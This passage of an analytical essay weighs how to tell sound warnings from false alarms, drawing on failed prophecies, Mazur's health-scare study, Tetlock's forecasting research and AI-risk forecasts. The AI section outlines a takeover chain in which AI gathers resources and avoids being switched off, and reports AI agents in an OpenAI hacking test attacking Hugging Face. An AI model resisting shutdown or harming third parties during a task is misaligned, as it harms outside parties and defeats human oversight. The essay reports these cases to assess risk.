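Kelly has strong evidence about the recruiting and the interference, but he slightly overstates the loss of belief. Laughead told the same magazine, "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted", which sounds more like a new excuse than a change of mind. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief, in *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general after the failure. He also doubts that the study's flaws damage the theory of cognitive dissonance as much as Kelly thinks, and the theory has plenty of support from laboratory experiments. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *Debunking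 When Prophecy Fails*, saw little evidence that the psychologists knew their central claims were false. The commenter also observed that, if Kelly is right, Festinger's team made a bold prediction, saw it fail, and still spent years winning converts to it.

Later studies of other groups mostly failed to find the surge in recruiting. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden watched a Pentecostal group whose predicted disaster did not arrive, and reported in 1962 that the group did not recruit more afterward. Kelly's second article, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), argues that a failed date usually ends the group. Scholars missed this partly through survivorship bias, since a religion that lasts is much easier to study than one that broke up in a week. Some groups do last. The Seventh-day Adventists, for example, grew out of the Millerites, who had expected Christ to return in 1844. Kelly finds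 that groups fare better when they base a prophecy on a widely accepted authority such as the Bible than when they base it on one leader's visions.

So persistence after a failed date is less typical of religious believers than Lindzen's comparison implies. It is still a good reason to distrust anyone who does it, whether the forecast was religious or scientific. One exception is a movement that survives because its main claim never depended on the date. Climate science had no reason to collapse when Arctic summer ice outlasted Maslowski's forecast, because most models had put the loss of that ice decades later.

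### Critics who keep the faith

People who dismiss warnings sometimes pass these tests and sometimes fail them. Representative Doolittle clearly refused a test when he would not name an ozone study he had read. People who give warnings can be shunned as well as those who dissent from them, as Rowland was when university chemistry departments largely stopped inviting him to speak. Julian Simon's claim that the population could keep growing for seven billion years looks more like faith in progress than an inference from metal prices.

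Neither this nor Gore's sermons show whether the warnings are true. A critic may believe in progress as an article of faith and still be right about whether a predicted famine will happen, as Simon was.

Other critics behaved much better. After years of resistance, DuPont kept its promise to give up CFCs if the evidence turned against them. Mashnich and Bashkirtsev, the solar physicists who bet that the world would cool, were wrong, but they had made a testable claim and agreed in advance on which years to compare.

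## Which features separated sound warnings from false alarms?

Two features separated sound warnings from false alarms better than the rest, though neither did so cleanly. Sound warnings came more often from ordinary research at established institutions, and people other than the warners had usually confirmed the mechanism. The evidence for both features is thin. For the first, it comes mainly from one study of 31 health scares, and for the second, from a few famous disputes whose outcomes are already well known.

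### Thirty-one old health scares

*True Warnings and False Alarms* (Mazur, 2004) seems to be the only systematic attempt to find early signs that a warning is true. Starting from Edward Lawless's 1977 collection of technology controversies, Mazur, an engineer and sociologist, took 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971, on subjects such as fluoridated water, DDT, nuclear weapons tests and birth control pills. For each one, he recorded what people could have known at the outset, including who raised the alarm, what biases its main sponsors had, and how the press covered it. He judged whether each warning was true from the research of the following decades.

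Mazur judged 18 of the warnings true (58 per cent) and 13 false. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing conventional work at orthodox institutions were true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared when the news wasn't already full of other health scares, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in Resources, the magazine of the think tank that published the book.

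Neither the amount nor the tone of news coverage helped predict whether a warning was true, and warnings that sources or journalists had hyped were as likely to be true as the others. Critics often call a warning apocalyptic in reaction to its publicity, as many did with nuclear winter, and this finding counts against doing so.

A made-up split of the cases, consistent with Mazur's totals, gives an idea of how much the source should change anyone's mind. Suppose 16 of the warnings came from scientific institutions and 13 of those were true, compared with 5 of the other 15. The likelihood ratio for a scientific source is then

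(13/18) / (3/13) ≈ 3.1

Learning that a warning came from scientists would raise a 20 per cent chance that it was sound to 44 per cent. But with so few cases, a handful of wrong verdicts would matter. If Mazur had misjudged two warnings in each group in ways that favored the scientists, the corrected shares of sound warnings would be 69 per cent for scientists and 47 per cent for the other group, instead of 81 and 33.

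Mazur's method probably favors the scientists a little, because he judged the warnings by what scientists came to believe. He defends it by arguing that scientists reach consensus on many hazards, given time. That seems fair for a hazard like thalidomide, but less so for hazards scientists still argue about. Hansen and Tickner, who took many of their 88 alleged false alarms from Mazur and three other books, complain that writers on false alarms use different criteria and often don't state them clearly.

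The choice of cases is also a problem. The journal Choice called the collection "heterogenic" and pointed out that nobody had done a comparable study of warnings that were neither hyped nor heeded but later proved true. Mazur planned to use more than 40 cases, according to his grant abstract on Grantome. If he left out the hardest ones to judge, his hallmarks will look more reliable than they are.

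*Silent Spring* breaks both of his rules. Carson wrote it as a journalist and citizen, and it came out soon after a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about thalidomide.

Mazur's rule about sources can be tested on seven warnings from the later disputes whose outcomes are fairly clear. Those about ozone, global warming, pandemics in general and faulty Y2K software were sound, while those about mass famine, social collapse from Y2K and the 1976 swine flu were false alarms. The rule classifies five of the seven correctly. It misclassifies the sound warning about Y2K software, which a programmer gave in a trade magazine, and it gives no clear answer on swine flu, because the Center for Disease Control was both a government agency and a respected laboratory. The rule is right about famine only if Ehrlich is treated as the author of a popular book and not as a Stanford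 biologist.

### Cassandras chosen after the fact

In their 2017 book *Warnings*, Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, who both served on the US National Security Council, describe modern experts who foresee disasters but aren't believed. They call them Cassandras, after the woman in Greek myth who foresaw the fall of Troy. A 2017 Shelf Awareness review calls the book's seven historical case studies "accurate visions of looming disasters". They include Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

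Clarke and Eddy use these cases to build a "Cassandra coefficient" for judging new warnings. Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, counts 24 factors in it and says analysts are supposed to weigh them by judgment rather than formula. Clarke told Big Think that the factors fall under four headings: the person giving the warning, the decision maker, the issue and the critics.

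Some of the factors are plausible evidence that a warning is true, such as a warner with proven expertise who relies on data. According to MIT News, Clarke said at MIT that real Cassandras give their data to other experts and ask them to "prove me wrong". But many of the factors only explain why officials ignore warnings, such as that the disaster has never happened before, that no agency is clearly responsible for it, or that the warner is unpleasant to deal with. A crank who predicts something unprecedented can easily meet all three of these conditions.

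All seven historical warnings came true, so they can't show whether the same factors are just as common among false alarms. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) makes this point about the person who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008. Thousands of similarly competent people warn of problems at some company, and the reviewer, a professional investor, ignores most of them because the good warnings look too much like the bad ones. The reviewer also applied the coefficient to the Madoff warning. The warner scored high, the decision makers moderate, and the warning and its critics low, so the method would have given fairly low priority to one of the book's successes.

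Fukushima offers a better comparison. Many people apparently warned that Japan's precautions overlooked the evidence of a huge tsunami in 869. One of them was believed, and a nuclear site got adequate protection. The only difference the reviewer could find was that this person had been more confident, or perhaps louder, and neither trait shows who had the better evidence. Clarke and Eddy mention the population bomb and Y2K only briefly.

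They also examined seven possible future disasters, including pandemics, nuclear winter, rising seas and asteroid impacts. In *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke called the experts warning of them "very likely to be right". COVID-19 arrived less than three years after the book came out. The pandemic warning was a success, though not a very surprising one. Bayesian Investor had remarked that experts would probably call pandemic precautions inadequate however good they were.

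### Experts with one big idea

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided hindsight bias by collecting forecasts before anyone knew the results. About 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists gave him some 28,000 predictions on subjects such as inflation, elections and war. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that the average expert was slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a rule that always predicted more of the same.

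In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) found that experts' style of thinking mattered more to their accuracy than their politics or qualifications. "Hedgehogs" explained most things with one big idea and often called outcomes certain or impossible. "Foxes" drew on many ideas, talked in probabilities, and made better forecasts. He also found that optimists did no better or worse than pessimists, so gloom alone is no reason to distrust a forecast. A hedgehog's forecast of total upheaval is more suspect, because hedgehogs predicted too much change.

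Hedgehogs also learned less from their mistakes than foxes. *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte's summary of Tetlock's 2005 book, reports that after a failed forecast, hedgehogs lowered their confidence in the view behind it by 19 per cent of the amount required by Bayes' theorem, and foxes by 59 per cent. If an expert's confidence should have fallen from 80 to 50 per cent, a typical hedgehog's would have fallen to about 74 and a typical fox's to about 62. After a success, hedgehogs raised their confidence by 80 per cent of the required amount and foxes by 60, so a hedgehog who was right half the time could become steadily more confident.

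The Atlantic's *The Peculiar Blindness Of Experts* (2019) classes both Ehrlich and Julian Simon as hedgehogs, so the label can't explain why Simon won their bet. Rowland also had one big idea and defended it fiercely, and he was right. Tetlock acknowledged in Conversations with Tyler's *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox (Ep. 93)* (2020) that great achievements in science often come from hedgehogs.

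Hedgehogs sometimes get the most surprising predictions right. Some foresaw civil war in Yugoslavia and the end of the internet bubble, but others wrongly predicted a global depression and nuclear attacks by developing nations. Gardner and Tetlock write in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that it is a value judgment whether the occasional spectacular success is worth so many false alarms. The economist John Cochrane had argued, in *In Defense of the Hedgehogs* (Cato Unbound, 2011), that people should insure against events based on how painful they would be as well as how likely they are.

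Most of these forecasts were about politics, which is very different from ozone chemistry. A follow-up study suggests that the value of expertise depends heavily on the question. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no advantage even in the short run. The samples were small and the forecasters had to rush, but the results suggest checking whether a field's experts beat outsiders over five years before trusting their 25-year forecasts.

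Vivid detail in a warning is another reason for caution. Gardner and Tetlock cite experiments in which people rated a dam collapse causing mass drowning in California as more likely than mass drowning there from any cause, which can't be right because the second includes the first. In Tetlock's exercises, experts who imagined a scenario came to think it more likely, and foxes were more prone to this than hedgehogs. Ehrlich's imagined famines and Carson's silent town may both have gained credibility this way, regardless of the evidence behind them.

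### Six features and seven verdicts

The table below shows which of six plausible signs of a sound warning were present in the seven warnings with fairly clear verdicts and in the nuclear winter warning. As far as possible, the entries reflect what people knew while each warning was in the news.

| Warning | Mechanism confirmed by others | Measured early sign | Stated condition and date | Rival groups agree | Estimates revised up and down | No ready way to adapt |
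|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone (sound) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warming (sound) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Y2K software (sound) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Pandemics in general (sound) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mass famine (false) | Partly | Yes | Date only | Partly | No | No |
| Y2K collapse (false) | No | No | Date only | No | No | No |
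| Swine flu, 1976 (false) | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Nuclear winter (undecided) | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

A confirmed mechanism best separates the two groups, with a "yes" for all four sound warnings and for none of the false alarms. This is partly circular, because the mechanism is one of the four claims that decide whether a warning counts as sound. Some of the "yes" and "no" entries are also debatable. In 1968 many people would have called the famine mechanism confirmed, since populations had often outgrown their harvests before. In 1976 the government's laboratory had found a new virus that passed between soldiers, but that didn't show it could spread across a country.

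Knowing the mechanism also doesn't tell anyone where or when the harm will appear, as the unforeseen hole over Antarctica showed.

Measured early signs were a poor guide to which warnings were sound, because they show that something has started but not that it will continue. The infected recruits at Fort Dix and India's failed monsoons before Ehrlich's book were both clear early signs, but both warnings were false alarms. The ozone warning was sound, yet for its first decade the only measurements behind it were of CFCs building up in the air, not of ozone loss.

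A stated condition and date mainly help people find out later who was right. Gary North named the exact day of his catastrophe, while the sound warning about pandemics named no date. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that vague forecasts can be difficult or impossible to judge afterward. Conditional forecasts can be hard to judge too. Gardner and Tetlock point out that if people do roughly what a forecaster specified and the predicted result doesn't follow, the forecaster can always say that the condition wasn't quite met.

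Agreement between rival groups was the second-best sign of a sound warning. Exxon's scientists had reason to hope that university climatologists were wrong, but the two groups' projections were nearly the same. Tetlock said on the podcast Conversations with Tyler that when forecasters who normally disagree converge on an answer, the average of their forecasts is probably too cautious. Agreement is much weaker evidence when the groups share an assumption. The Paddock brothers and Ehrlich both expected famine in the 1970s because they projected the same trends, and the ozone models of the early 1980s all omitted the same chemical reactions.

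Revisions in both directions suggest that a warning is sound, but they take time to appear. The National Academy of Sciences took eight years to raise its ozone estimate and then cut it, and nobody in 1974 could have waited that long. The pattern of revisions is also misleading when people are fixing the problem. Predictions of Y2K trouble mostly fell during 1999, as they should have, because programmers were repairing the software.

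The last feature, the lack of a ready way to adapt, best explains why the famine forecast failed. High-yielding wheat was already growing in India when Ehrlich's book appeared, and farmers had good reason to plant more of it. Nobody had a comparable reason to stop releasing CFCs, since the damage fell mostly on other people. But adapting may reduce the harm without stopping the process behind it. Better storm shelters, for example, have saved many lives but do not slow global warming. The 1976 flu warning is also an exception, because it was a false alarm even though people had no ready defense against the new flu.

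### What the critics offered instead

Critics, too, can be sorted by what they offered in place of the warning. The examples below, from the six disputes, illustrate the kinds of argument but are not a representative sample.

| Critic | Warning | Main argument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julian Simon | Famine and scarcity | Rival mechanism: shortages raise prices, which bring new supplies | Right about famine |
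| Fred Singer | Smoke from Kuwait's oil fires | Rival mechanism: the smoke stays low and rains out | Right |
| A Brazilian meteorologist | Ozone | Rival mechanism: the chlorine comes from volcanoes and sea spray | Wrong |
| Richard Lindzen | Warming | Rival mechanism: clouds offset most of it | Wrong |
| Ross Anderson | Y2K | Tests of his own university's systems | Right about most small organizations |
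| Health Research Group | Swine flu, 1976 | Motive: a plot to waste public money | Right |
| Wolfgang Wodarg | H1N1, 2009 | Motive: drug company profits | Partly right |
| An aerosol executive | Ozone | Motive: Soviet disinformation | Wrong |
| Seitz | Nuclear winter | Resemblance to earlier doomsday forecasts | Partly right |
| James Inhofe | Warming | Resemblance to religious faith | Wrong |
| Giorgio Agamben | COVID-19 | Resemblance: medicine has become a religion | Wrong |

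The table gives only weak evidence that critics who offered a rival mechanism were right more often than those who relied on motive or resemblance. Of the four critics with a rival mechanism, two were right and two were wrong. Of the six who relied on motive or resemblance, one was right, two were partly right and three were wrong. Wodarg and the Health Research Group did well mainly because the warnings they suspected were too high for other reasons, such as the early fatality estimates in 2009. Some critics used more than one argument; Lindzen, for example, also made the comparison with religion.

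A rival mechanism doesn't make a critic right, but it does give researchers something to measure, such as how high the Kuwaiti smoke rose.

The most useful critics found the step a forecast depended on and checked it. Anderson did this when he tested the university's computers before the date, and the Sussex group did it when they let technology keep improving in the World3 model. Their results were informative whether or not the warning was sound. Critics who only compared the warning to religion had nothing to revise when new measurements came in.

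### Why almost any rule will fit

Seven known verdicts are far too few to test six features, let alone 24. Suppose Clarke and Eddy's 24 factors were meaningless, and a coin toss decided whether each warning had each factor. One factor would match all seven verdicts, either by always being present in the sound warnings and absent from the false ones or the other way round, with probability

2 × (1/2)⁷ = 1/64

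The chance that at least one of the 24 would match perfectly is

1 − (63/64)²⁴ ≈ 0.31

So an analyst would have nearly a one in three chance of finding a "perfect" hallmark that meant nothing. If the analyst could also try rules that combine two factors, such as "has both of these" or "has this one or lacks that one", there would be more than two thousand rules to choose from, and about seven would fit all the verdicts by luck.

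The six features in the table are more plausible predictors than coin tosses, because there were reasons to expect most of them to matter. But anyone filling in the table today knows how the disputes ended and may be tempted to write "partly" where it makes a feature fit the outcomes better. Mechanism is the only feature that separates all the sound warnings from all the false alarms, and it would no longer do so if its swine flu entry were changed from "partly" to "yes".

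## What does the record say about AI warnings called a doomsday cult?

The record can't show whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and the best-known scenario doesn't predict one before 2030. But people have also forecast how fast AI would improve, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. Most forecasters expected too little progress, while the best-known scenario predicted somewhat too much.

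The main warning is that companies will build AI much more capable than people, fail to give it the goals they intended, and lose control of it. Humanity might then die out. People who compare this warning to religion and people who take it seriously both cite the history of earlier warnings.

### From promises of heaven to warnings of doom

The comparison of AI predictions to apocalyptic religion started with people who welcomed the machines. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) examined popular science books by writers who hoped to copy their minds into computers and live forever. He found three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses in them: alienation from the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and humans remade in purified bodies. His paper is therefore better evidence about promises of salvation by machine than about warnings of extinction.

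In a later essay, *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci asked why anyone should believe these promises when no apocalyptic vision had ever come true. But he thought a chart of technical progress was at least a better basis for a forecast than a vision in the night, because progress can be measured. He also wrote that the future imagined by the roboticist Hans Moravec looked little closer in 2018 than in the 1980s. That still seems right about uploading minds, but not about machines that can do intellectual work.

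*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) compares AI warnings to apocalyptic faith. It cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world, most of them from Judaism, Christianity and Islam. It then fits AI into a six-stage story: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue, and utopia. Thelot concludes that the similarities make the warnings "of less concern in the making of policy".

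This doesn't follow, because Thelot's own example of a rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second, and an asteroid can be real. The AI version also combines the beliefs of two groups, since most predictions of utopia come from optimists and most predictions of extinction come from pessimists. Some people do believe both are possible, so Thelot didn't invent the pattern, but it doesn't show whether the machines would be dangerous.

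Ben Landau-Taylor argues more carefully in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026) that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". In his account, intellectuals first describe something that could end civilization in principle. Some of them then argue, using much looser assumptions, that it will happen soon. Activists and journalists drop the caveats, and most people lose interest after twenty or thirty years. He adds that each prediction still needs to be judged on its technical merits.

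Two of Landau-Taylor's examples support the people who gave the warnings more than he acknowledges. In the 1930s the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilization. The war killed about 7 per cent of Europeans, so Baldwin overestimated the disaster, but his warning was not a false alarm. Landau-Taylor also credits "the normal operation of industry" with solving the CFC problem, but manufacturers resisted for over a decade and governments needed a treaty to end production.

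The computer scientist Cal Newport uses the strongest religious language. In autumn 2025, he wrote in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* that some AI safety circles treat the arrival of vastly superhuman AI as "an article of faith". In September 2026, the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and several colleagues publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. Newport described their beliefs as a "futurist eschatology" in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* and said they saw themselves as prophets.

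Newport rejects the forecast of extinction but would still restrict much of the work that worries the forecasters. He called a consumer boycott "a good start", suggested that Congress might act, and wants companies to stop giving AI systems hacking tools and letting the systems run unsupervised for days.

### Which list does AI belong on?

How likely AI warnings seem to be right depends largely on which past claims they are compared with. If they belong with the dates on Thelot's list, they have almost no chance of being right. More than half of the 31 health scares that Allan Mazur studied proved true, so AI warnings deserve serious attention if they are more like those. Both lists include claims that critics found absurd at the time. DuPont's chairman called the ozone theory a science fiction tale, but the theory was sound. Comparing AI warnings to religious prophecy groups them with the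 dates on Thelot's list.

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a student essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, classes warnings about climate change as scientific and warnings about AI as religious. It does so because climate models had predicted warming well, while AI researchers had repeatedly promised too much. One example is Japan's Fifth Generation project, which cost $850 million and ended in disappointment in 1992. The student concluded that people trying to do the most good should prioritize climate change over AI.

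One reader replied that a scientist had proposed the greenhouse effect in 1824, long before anyone measured the warming, and asked whether that made him a prophet. Another pointed out that recent forecasts of AI progress had mostly been too cautious. The student hadn't known this and agreed that it made the risk somewhat more credible. Past accuracy is a sensible test, and AI forecasts do much better on it now than when the student wrote.

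### How much of the mechanism has anyone tested?

The warning depends on a chain of claims:

1. AI becomes better than people at most intellectual work, including AI research.
2. It speeds up its own improvement.
3. Its goals differ from the ones its developers intended.
4. It gathers resources and avoids being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, and his standard example is a machine told to make paperclips that uses up the earth to make more.
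5. It becomes too powerful for people to stop.

Newport challenges the argument's first step, the assumption that superintelligence is feasible. He says nobody would sit through a talk on fences for cloned tyrannosaurs until the speaker had shown that cloning one was feasible. A safety researcher replied in the comments that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning, and founders of the field feared it could kill everyone, people should certainly discuss the fences. The researcher shares Newport's doubt that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, will lead to superintelligence, but thinks another method could well do so within twenty years.

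Some evidence of unintended behavior comes from an OpenAI experiment in the summer of 2026, in which AI agents working on a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Newport, who discusses the experiment in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, blames OpenAI for removing restrictions and containing the agents poorly. He also notes that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records from ordinary coding agents and found no severe incidents. The attack shows that agents can do real damage while pursuing an assigned task, but not that they have lasting goals of their own or that people couldn't stop them.

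The ozone warning was much easier to check than warnings about AI, because chemists could calculate ozone loss from measured reactions. Researchers have no formula for calculating, from a model's test results, how likely a much stronger model is to turn against people, so every published probability of extinction is someone's judgment.

### Signs that AI is speeding up AI research

The best early evidence concerns the second claim in the chain. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that the company's models had gained about 29 points a year on a combined test score since October 2025, up from about 15 before, according to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026). That is 1.9 times the earlier pace (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

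METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80 per cent of the extra speed came from AI itself. The pace due to AI alone, relative to the old rate, is then roughly

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

This figure depends on uncertain assumptions. When METR changed its assumptions about test difficulty, the total speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, which would put AI's contribution between about 1.1 and 2.5. The 80 per cent is explicitly a guess. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the supporting evidence.

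Even a solid measurement would only show that AI is improving faster, not that people will lose control of it.

### When the manufacturers give the warning

Many of the people warning about AI are also building it, whereas in the ozone and climate disputes, the companies responsible for the hazards mostly played them down.

Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders, joined a collective appeal in July 2026. It also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Evan Hubinger. Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely, and has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote after Coxon's resignation that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10 per cent. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

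In Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, Russell Johnson of the University of Chicago Divinity School cites *The AI Con*, in which Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue that some signers of public warnings are sincere, while others use the supposed danger to attract investment. Johnson adds that visions of an AI apocalypse make the technology seem powerful and inevitable. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, does use such language in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describing humanity's encounter with AI as "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable".

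A wish to sell AI explains an executive's warning better than it explains Hinton's or Coxon's, since both left their jobs. Warnings are also a risky way to sell AI, as Newport's calls for a boycott and for action by Congress show. Still, staff at competing AI companies are a weaker check on one another than Exxon's scientists were on university climatologists. Many of them share the same ideas about superintelligence and read the same authors, which may partly explain why they agree.

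### Dates that moved in both directions

Many AI warnings give no date, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the extinction warning, deliberately gives none. The main exception is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It describes AI automating its own research during 2027. In one ending, AI kills all humans by mid-2030.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written for the launch, answered the question of whether the authors really expected such speed with "Sort of no". They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI to reach human level, but their median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. They have since changed their forecasts several times:

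| Update | Forecast | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | AI codes autonomously in the early 2030s, and superintelligence arrives in 2034 | Later |
| April 2026 | Automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) and from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Eli Lifland) | Earlier |
| August 2026 | Small changes | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human researchers likely arrives in 2027 | Much earlier |

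The rows describe different milestones, so the dates aren't directly comparable. The January change was also smaller than it looked, because the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* compared the new dates with the scenario's 2027. Kokotajlo said the group's estimates were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario and were now "a bit longer still".

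The AI Futures Project changed its dates before they passed and gave reasons, unlike prophets who simply set a new date when the old one fails. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that new models were completing longer programming tasks than expected. Kokotajlo had thought the length of task that AI could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, and he cut this to four. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the November change came mainly from the METR report. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. A surprise that large is a reason to doubt the model, as they did, but also to doubt the measurement, because it depends on a guess.

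The forecasts are also conditional. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) state in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The group is also urging companies to slow down. If companies do, the forecast for 2027 will be untested, but critics may well count it as a failed prediction.

### Which claims can already be scored?

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) check their own scenario. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and in August they raised this estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. They chose how to combine the measures, but anyone can check the individual predictions. For example, they expected AI to score 85 per cent on a standard programming test by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5.

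Most other forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts from several groups with the results. The general public and people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had a stake in the answer because he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, but he also reports his own misses. He had expected AI to score 32 per cent on a hard mathematics test by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 per cent by September.

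| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| AI will not solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | Wrong. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof |
| The best coding models struggle to get beyond basic demos (Newport, autumn 2025) | Out of date within a year. He now says millions of developers use coding agents every day |
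| The largest AI company will earn $38 billion a year by September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | Too low. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion |
| China will have merged its AI projects by mid-2026 (*AI 2027*) | Apparently wrong |
| AI will have no large effect on total output or employment by now (most forecasters) | Right |
| AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe | Undecided |

Dismissing rapid progress as hype was therefore a mistake, but that doesn't mean the extinction warning is well founded. In the climate dispute, too, forecasts of warming were much more accurate than forecasts of imminent collapse. All four claims about the AI catastrophe (its mechanism, size, timing, and what happens without action) are undecided.

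Waiting may not soon show whether the AI warnings are right, just as a few years without a pandemic are little evidence about the risk of one. Someone might begin by thinking that the risk of extinction within a decade is equally likely to be 10 per cent or zero. After ten years without extinction, they should still give the 10 per cent estimate a 47 per cent chance of being right.
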